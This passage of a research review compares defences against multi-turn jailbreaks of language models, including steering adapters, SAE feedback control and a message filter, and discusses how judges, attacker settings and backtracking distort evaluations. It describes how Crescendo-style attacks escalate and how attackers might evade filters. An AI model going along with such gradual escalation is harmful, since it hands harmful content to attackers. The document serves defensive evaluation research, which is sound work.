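For both kinds of object, the run with the strongest defence also refused safe prompts most often. Researchers who compare defences at one fixed strength can therefore mistake a more cautious model for a better defence.

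Lowet and Kurzeja addressed this by testing the difference objects at four values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.25 and the refusal direction at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. They plotted defence versus over-refusal, and both rose smoothly with strength. Against multi-turn attacks, the difference LoRA, which edits the model's weights, gave a better trade-off than the refusal direction at every strength tested. The difference ReLU steer gave a stronger defence only at $\alpha = 1$ or above, where it also refused more safe prompts.

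The sweep did not include coding or tool use, so an operator can't tell from it whether a setting of 0.75 would keep most of the defence and restore the lost programming ability. If that setting did both, the operator could run the adapter at a low strength and raise it for users a monitor has flagged, as Lowet and Kurzeja suggest.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with one training run each. The effects were generally in the same direction but somewhat smaller, and they varied more between kinds of object. The difference ReLU steer made Llama produce broken answers in simulated office tasks with email access. All four models are small by current standards.

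Lowet and Kurzeja ran no white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute gradients through the defended model. They intend the adapters for companies that serve models through an API, where attackers would not have that access. The omission matters less than it seems for a model with downloadable weights, because a user could remove the adapter.

### Feedback control of an SAE feature

Most steering is open-loop, meaning the operator chooses the steering strength in advance and nothing measures the result. In closed-loop control, such as a thermostat, a sensor measures the result and the controller adjusts its next action accordingly.

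Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, shows that popular steering methods correspond to the simplest kind of controller, a proportional one, whose correction is proportional to the current error. Clamping is an easy example. It adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$, so the correction equals the gap between the feature's value and its target. A fuller controller computes

$$\text{correction}_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I \sum_{j \le t} e_j + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

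where $e_t$ is the error at step $t$ and the three constants set the weight of each term. The second term adds up past errors, so a small shortfall that persists leads to a growing correction. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and helps prevent overshooting.

Suppose a feature stays 2 below its target for four steps. With $K_P = 0.5$, the proportional term contributes 1 at each step. With $K_I = 0.1$, the integral term contributes 0.2, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Nguyen's method accumulates errors from layer to layer. Against a multi-turn attack, accumulating them from token to token would be more useful, because the attack gradually weakens the model's resistance over the conversation.

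The Cal Poly thesis, completed in June 2026, explores feedback over multiple tokens. It uses SAE features to make Gemma 2 2B refuse more often under multi-turn attack while still answering harmless multi-turn prompts. Against the GOAT attacker, feedback control raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 29.2% to 48%, while noncompliance with harmless prompts rose from 2.1% to 3.3%. The system runs in real time.

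Going by these figures, GOAT's success rate fell from 70.8% to 52%, or by about a quarter. Noncompliance rose by 1.2 points, far less than over-refusal rose with clamping or constitutional adapters. The tests may not be equivalent, though, since many safe prompts in XSTest and WildGuard are designed to look alarming.

The full text is under embargo until 31 May 2029, so only the abstract is public. The abstract does not give the number of conversations, the features or the control rule, and it reports no test of general ability. Without the number of conversations, readers cannot tell whether the rise from 2.1% to 3.3% is due to chance.

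The control rule matters because a refusal feature is normally low in harmless conversations too. A controller that held it at a fixed high value would have the same drawback as always-on clamping, and a term that adds up past errors would push harder with every token. A workable system needs a measurement that distinguishes an attack from ordinary talk, or a target that changes with the conversation. The low noncompliance rate suggests that the thesis has some solution, but nobody outside the project can yet check what it is.

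### The neural barrier function

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) uses "steering" in a different sense. Its defence filters the user's messages to keep the dialogue safe and does not edit activations. It draws on the same branch of control theory as BarrierSteer, but works on whole messages.

#### How the filter works

A small pretrained language model first turns each message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Let $u_k$ be the embedding of the user's message at turn $k$ and $z_k$ that of the reply. The defence summarises the conversation in a state $s_k$ of 768 numbers, which it updates at every turn:

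$$s_k = f(s_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k \approx g(s_k, u_k), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks that Hu and colleagues trained to predict the embedding of each reply. This training forces the state to retain the parts of the history that help determine what the model writes next.

A third network estimates how dangerous the next reply would be. GPT-4o had scored every reply in the training conversations from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. From the state and the new message, the network predicts a probability $P(y)$ for each score $y$ and computes

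$$h(s_{k-1}, u_k) = P(5) - \max_{y \le 4} P(y).$$

The filter blocks the message if $h + \eta \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is an adjustable safety margin. Suppose the probability is 30% for a score of 5 and 28%, 20%, 12% and 10% for the other four scores. Then $h$ is 0.02 and the filter blocks the message, even though the reply has a 70% chance of being safe.

In one example, an attacker discusses heist films and gradually moves towards a plan for a robbery. $h$ is −0.56 at the first message and later stays just below zero. At the sixth message it reaches 0.0002, and the filter blocks the request for the plan.

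The learned safe region is the set of states from which no plausible next message would lead to an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if every plausible message keeps it in such a state, now and one turn later. Because nobody can list every plausible message, Hu and colleagues assume in training that the messages from known attacks are the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only the message that has arrived. The proof therefore assumes that the learned networks are accurate and that the known attacks are representative, and neither assumption holds exactly.

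Training also uses a one-turn lookahead in the early part of each attack. When Hu and colleagues trained without the lookahead, ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo at $\eta = 0$ rose from 13.5% to 38.5%.

#### Results in the original tests

Hu and colleagues trained the filter on attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo and then placed it in front of other models. Each entry gives the result without the filter, then with it. The first three rows use $\eta = 0.001$.

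| Model | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 0.4% → 2.6% | 87.0% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 7.8% → 9.6% | 66.0% → 46.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.5% → 1.5% | 38.0% → 15.5% | 8.7% → 10.0% | 78.5% → 56.1% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 5.2% → 12.2% | not reported |
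| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 3.5% → 7.4% | not reported |

The filter nearly stopped ActorAttack. It cut Crescendo's success by more than half on most models, but by less than a fifth on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike activation steering, it can protect models that the operator reaches only through an API.

The MMLU scores fell by about 20 points or more, although the model behind the filter was unchanged. Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as a wrong answer, so on Llama 3 8B the filter must have blocked nearly 30% of the questions the model would have got right. They attribute the loss to general-knowledge questions asked without context. The filter was trained on attack conversations, and an isolated exam question bears little resemblance to the harmless parts of those conversations. The problem hardly showed up on XSTest, so relying on a single over-refusal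 test can be misleading.

Small changes in the margin $\eta$ have large effects. At $\eta = 0$, Llama 3 8B kept an MMLU score of 64.5%, but Crescendo still succeeded 36% of the time. Raising $\eta$ to 0.001 halved Crescendo's success rate and lowered the MMLU score by another 18 points. Many harmless questions evidently have values of $h$ within a thousandth of the boundary. Hu and colleagues recommend $\eta = 0.0005$ as a compromise. Around that value, Llama's MMLU score was between 56% and 60% and ActorAttack succeeded about 5% of the time, but they did not report results for Crescendo there.

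They also tested an adaptive attack in which Crescendo's attacker sampled three candidate messages at each turn and sent the one with the highest $h$. This attack succeeded 43.5% of the time against the filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 43.0% for ordinary Crescendo. But the filter blocks messages with a high $h$, so an attacker trying to get past it would choose the lowest value. The test therefore gives little evidence about deliberate evasion.

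#### Tests by other groups

Two other groups used the neural barrier function as a baseline for their own defences, and it did much worse than in Hu and colleagues' tests. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) ran seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the filter lowered their average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. It again nearly stopped ActorAttack, whose success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.5%, but Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 60.0% and X-Teaming's from 90.8% to 85.8%. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on GPT-4o, the model on which Hu and colleagues had cut Crescendo's success by more than half. In the *D-Judge* tests, Crescendo's success rate fell only from 81.8% to 75.5%, and the average over five attacks fell from 58.3% to 50.2%.

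Researchers proposing a rival defence have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, and small changes in $\eta$ make a large difference here. The attacks were also stronger, since Crescendo succeeded much more often against the same undefended GPT-4o. Still, a defence should work against stronger versions of an attack it was trained on. The filter may have learned patterns specific to particular attack programs more than the general way a conversation escalates.

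Miah and colleagues' own defence lowered the average success rate of the same seven attacks to 14.5%, with almost no increase in refusals of safe prompts. They trained the model to write a short analysis of the conversation before each reply, weighing an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one. The defence requires retraining and several hundred extra tokens per turn, but it did much better on these attacks than the barrier function.

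### What each defence tracks across turns

| Defence | What it changes | What it carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional adapter | Activations or weights, at every token | Nothing of its own; the history reaches it through the model's activations |
| SAE feedback control | SAE features, and through them activations | Measurements over multiple tokens |
| Neural barrier function | Which messages reach the model | A 768-number state, updated once per turn |

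A constitutional adapter has no memory, but it acts on the earlier turns as well as the current one, which may help against Crescendo. The refusal direction was also active at every token but helped much less, so the defence's effect depends on what it adds as well as which tokens it acts on.

Feedback control can respond to an attack that weakens refusal slightly at every turn, because the accumulated error grows even if no single measurement looks alarming. *NeuroFilter* also uses changes across turns, but to detect attacks rather than to set a steering strength. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a simpler method, which limits how far activations can drift from the model's usual assistant persona. In case studies, this reduced harmful behaviour in long conversations, including some in which the user slowly escalated. The researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit on,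 so the user could not adapt to the changed replies.

The neural barrier function has the most explicit memory, but according to the published equations, its state depends only on the user's messages. The model's replies help to train the networks but never enter the state after training, so the filter would treat a conversation in which the model refused at turn three the same as one in which it complied. Crescendo's messages often make little sense without the model's replies, whereas ActorAttack's questions name the people and events they are about. This may be one reason the filter handles ActorAttack so much better.

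All three defences reset when the user opens a new conversation, unless the operator keeps a record for each account and uses it to start the next conversation with stronger steering or a wider margin.

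## How to tell whether steering has worked

To test steering, researchers compare the model with and without it, both on attacks and on ordinary work. The comparison is sound only if the difference is too large to be due to chance, the judge applies the same standard to both versions, the attacker can adapt to the defence, and the performance tests cover the kind of work people do with the model.

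### Chance

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature 22373 to 10, Crescendo's success rate on the pay gap goal rose from 23.7% to 27.5%. Taken at face value, steering made the model easier to attack. The standard error shows how far such a rate can move by chance. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent conversations, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With about 100 conversations per goal, the standard errors are 4.2 points for the first rate and 4.5 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.2 points. The rise was 3.9 points, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 16, so the test can't show whether steering helped or hurt on this goal. Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take about 1,000 conversations at each setting.

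The main result is much firmer. At a clamp of 12, the average success rate over all five goals fell by 23 points, with a standard error of about 3. But that standard error applies only to those five goals, and the reductions on them varied widely, at 42, 39, 24, 6 and 5 points. If the five are a sample of harmful goals in general, the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction is about 1 to 45 points. Narrowing it would require testing more goals, because more conversations about the same five would hardly help.

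The effectiveness of trained defences also varies between training runs. Across three runs of one constitutional adapter, the largest improvement against Crescendo was eight times the smallest, so a study with a single run could have reported either.

### One system prompt, two scores

O'Brien and colleagues' two Crescendo tests of Phi-3 Mini with only a system prompt come with identical single-turn scores, but the Crescendo results are very different:

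| Goal | Main experiment | Attention-steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Homemade weapon | 96.6% | 100% |
| Malware | 7.8% | 100% |
| Extremist manifesto | 6.7% | 71.0% |
| Pay gap article | 28.6% | 59.4% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 7.1% | 25.8% |
| Average | 29.4% | 71.2% |

Chance can't explain a rise from 8% to 100% on malware, so something in the attack or the scoring must have differed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the judge. They also expect absolute success rates to change as developers update PyRIT, the attack software they used.

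The discrepancy also distorts the main comparison of defences. In the second experiment, attention steering made the model slightly safer, lowering the rate from 71.2% to 67.7%. But the table lists that 67.7% alongside a no-defence rate of 55.9% from another experiment, which makes attention steering look harmful. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the baseline and every defence together, with the same attacker, judge and software version.

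### Errors by the judge

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The same answers can therefore produce very different attack success rates, depending on the judge.

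A poor judge can still support a fair comparison if it makes the same errors on both versions of the model. Suppose it flags a share $t$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If steering lowers the true rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$ without changing $t$ or $f$, the measured drop is $(t - f)(p_0 - p_1)$. With $t = 0.65$ and $f = 0.05$, a true drop from 60% to 40% is measured as a drop from 41% to 29%, which has the right sign but is too small.

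The comparison fails if steering changes the judge's errors, which it could. Gao found that adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. A model steered towards refusal may well write such a sentence and then comply. If this lowered $t$ from 0.65 to 0.30, the measured success rate would fall from 41% to 20% even though the model gave as many harmful answers as before.

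*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the attack, the type of harm and the model that wrote the answer. A judge that works well on an unsteered model may therefore misclassify answers from the steered version.

Those judges would probably do better in ordinary use, because the human-labelled set contains only answers that another automated judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had scored as harmful. The answers it scored as safe were left out, and most of those are probably easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people rated 78% of the labelled answers harmless, although its printed percentages swap the harmless and harmful shares. Some of the attacks made thousands of attempts per request, which gave the StrongREJECT judge many chances to score a harmless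 answer as harmful. Assogba and colleagues use the same judge for half of their safety score for CC-Delta, though their attacks make far fewer attempts.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with each turn of a test. O'Brien and colleagues count an attack as successful if any turn contains the harmful content. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would record a false success in about 10% of ten-turn conversations with only harmless replies.

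The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The judge's temperature, which sets how random its output is, also affects the measured success rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for ten verdicts on each answer and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Crescendo's success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of 0 and 32% at 1. Most of the lost successes may have been real, because a judge that flags a harmful answer 90% of the time will give ten "harmful" verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. The rates are rough, since the test used only ten prompts. A temperature of 0 makes verdicts nearly repeatable,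 and a majority vote over several verdicts would be less strict than requiring all of them to agree.

Neither step corrects a judge that is consistently wrong. To do that, people need to label a random sample of answers from the steered and unsteered models, including answers the judge passed as safe, without knowing which model produced each one. Lowet and Kurzeja reviewed some of their judge's verdicts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided the problem for five conversations by carrying out the attacks themselves.

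### The attacker's settings

"Crescendo" is also not one fixed test. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how multi-turn attacks unfold, ran it with the same PyRIT software as O'Brien and colleagues but gave the attacker fewer turns. The settings vary across studies:

| Study | Turns | Backtracks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10 | Allowed | Harmful content in any turn |
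| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 10 | Up to 10 | A judge's verdict, using written criteria |
| *PsychoPass* | 8 | Up to 2 | A score that crosses 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | 10 | Up to 10 | A StrongREJECT score above 0.5 |

Attacks that would have succeeded later count as failures under a lower turn limit, as do partial answers under a higher score threshold. Backtracking matters especially for steering because it erases the refusals that steering adds.

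Suppose an attack needs the model to accept five messages, and the model refuses each message 30% of the time. Steering doubles this to 60%. If refusals are independent and each backtrack erases one, the success rates are:

| Backtracks allowed | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 65% | 10% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 78% |

The steering is the same in every row, but the defence would look almost perfect in a study that allowed no backtracks and weak in one that allowed ten.

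The choice of attacking model also affects how often attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues swapped the parts of five multi-turn attacks one at a time and found that the part that writes the messages accounted for most of the difference in success, while the rules for rewording and retrying had moderate effects. O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker, and its safety training may have limited its attacks, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja used an attacker with its refusals removed. This may partly explain why Crescendo succeeded far more often against Lowet and Kurzeja's undefended model, though the target models and goals also differed.

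Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed substantially when all of them were given the same number of turns and retries and scored by the same judge. A defence can look better than it is if it is tested against a strong attack that is allowed too few turns or retries.

### How far the attacker adapts

A replayed attack sends messages prepared in advance, often for use against the unsteered model. A responsive attacker reads the steered model's replies and adjusts its next message. An informed attacker also knows how the defence works and searches for inputs that defeat it.

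| Kind of attack | O'Brien and colleagues | Assogba and colleagues | Lowet and Kurzeja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Optimised suffixes | Twelve fixed methods | Fixed jailbreak templates |
| Responsive | Crescendo, PAIR | PAIR | Crescendo, ActorAttack, PAIR |
| Informed | None | None | None |

O'Brien and colleagues generated their attack suffixes with steering switched off. Clamping two refusal features to 6 then stopped nearly all of these attacks. Clamping feature 22373 to 6 lowered PAIR's success rate from 91.4% to just 82.0%. The two attacks differ in other ways, and the suffix test clamped an extra feature, but someone who saw only the suffix results would still greatly overestimate what mild steering can do.

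Replaying a multi-turn attack gives the steered model a transcript that contains the unsteered model's replies. The steered model might have refused at the third message, but the transcript shows it complying, which can make steering look less effective than it is. A replay can also overstate the effect of steering, because the attacker can't reword a message that the steered model refuses. Replays are useful for studying activations, where the text has to stay the same, but they give a poor estimate of the attack's success rate.

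Fewer tests use attackers who know about the defence. The adaptive attack on BarrierSteer comes close to such a test, and it often succeeded where familiar attacks failed. In a reasonable test of a model behind an API, the attacker would have a description of the defence and many attempts.

### Measuring performance

MMLU, the most common test of lost performance, can miss damage to long answers, because mistakes build up over many tokens. Suppose steering adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token. A one-token answer has no such mistake 99% of the time, an answer of 100 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 300 tokens 5% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's results fit this pattern, with much larger losses on GSM8K than on MMLU.

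Solved examples in the prompt may hide more of the damage steering does to performance, because they show the model what an answer should look like. O'Brien and colleagues included five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, but most users supply none.

Raw scores can also mislead when guessing scores higher on some tests than on others. With feature 22373 at 12, Phi-3 Mini's TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 65.0% to 53.8%, a smaller drop than on MMLU. The sample TruthfulQA prompts have two possible answers, "True" and "False", so guessing would score about 50% if both were equally common. The model would then have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, as it did on MMLU.

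Evaluations should measure the quality of written answers separately. Assogba and colleagues' fluency rating revealed damage to Qwen that did not show up in its MMLU scores. They rated answers to harmful requests, but rating answers to harmless ones would better show what ordinary users experience. Evaluations should also test coding and tool use, since a small error can stop a program running or send the wrong instruction to another system. Constitutional adapters lowered scores on both far more than on MMLU.

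The most relevant performance test for a defence against multi-turn attacks is a long harmless conversation. O'Brien and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single messages, as did Lowet and Kurzeja. The hardest conversations would resemble a Crescendo attack without the harmful ending. One attack in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper opens with questions about Finland's defences in the Winter War, which a history student might also ask. A good test would include many such conversations and count how many the model completes without refusing, because one wrong refusal can spoil the rest of a conversation.

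Safety tests are also necessary when the steering has nothing to do with safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that such steering can weaken a model's refusals.

### Comparing defences at equal cost

Almost any steering method can make a model safe if the operator turns it up far enough, because a model that writes nonsense gives no useful help to an attacker. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the cost fixed. Assogba and colleagues set a limit $v$ on the loss of performance and choose the safest setting within it:

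$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; S(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_j(\text{none}) - U_j(\phi) \le v \ \text{ for every test } j,$$

where $\phi$ is a setting, $S$ is the safety score and $U_j$ is the score on performance test $j$. The limit applies to each test separately, so a good MMLU score can't make up for a collapse in arithmetic.

O'Brien and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show how the rule works. Here safety is the share of unsafe WildGuard prompts refused.

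| Feature and clamp | Safety | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% | n/a |
| 28305 at 2 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% | 4.6 |
| 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 18.2 |
| 22992 at 1.5 | 70.2% | 66.2% | 64.6% | 79.0% | 4.1 |
| 22992 at 2 | 73.1% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 10.6 |

With a limit of 10 points, the rule selects a clamp of 2 for feature 28305 and 1.5 for feature 22992. Feature 28305 is then the better choice, with 76.5% of unsafe prompts refused compared with 70.2%. It is also better with a limit of 20 points, at 80.0% compared with 73.1%. Choosing by refusal rate alone would favor feature 22992, which reached 91% at a clamp of 6, but MMLU accuracy at that setting was below 4%.

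The result depends on which settings the researchers tried. Clamping feature 22992 at 2 exceeded the 10-point limit by about half a point, so a clamp of 1.9 might have passed. The rule also covers only the harms that researchers measure. They should test for over-refusal, since clamping feature 28305 at 2 raised refusals of safe WildGuard prompts from 3.1% to 8.5%.

Repeating the selection for many values of $v$ produces a safety–utility curve, which shows how much safety each method provides at each cost. Assogba and colleagues did this for PAIR attacks on Llama, comparing CC-Delta with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers without an SAE:

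| Largest loss allowed | CC-Delta safety | CAA safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| 25 points | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| 50 points | 88.8 | 40.2 |
| No limit | 99.8 | 98.2 |

The two methods look equally good with no limit and very different at 25 points. But CC-Delta has two adjustable settings, the number of features and the steering strength, while CAA has only one. Having more settings to adjust makes it more likely that some combination does well by luck, so researchers should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

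The same chart should include a system prompt, because one is easy to add and can compete with steering even without tuning. In tests by Assogba and colleagues, a safety reminder beat CC-Delta on Llama even though they picked its wording at random from six versions for each request. Two of the six also told the model to ignore other instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues searched 52 features and several clamp values but report results for only one system prompt. A fair study should put similar effort into finding a good prompt, by trying many on a separate set of attacks and keeping the best. It should then test that prompt in long conversations, where Lowet and Kurzeja found that prompts lose their effect. Since operators can use a prompt and steering together, it should also test the combination and report how much steering adds to the best prompt.
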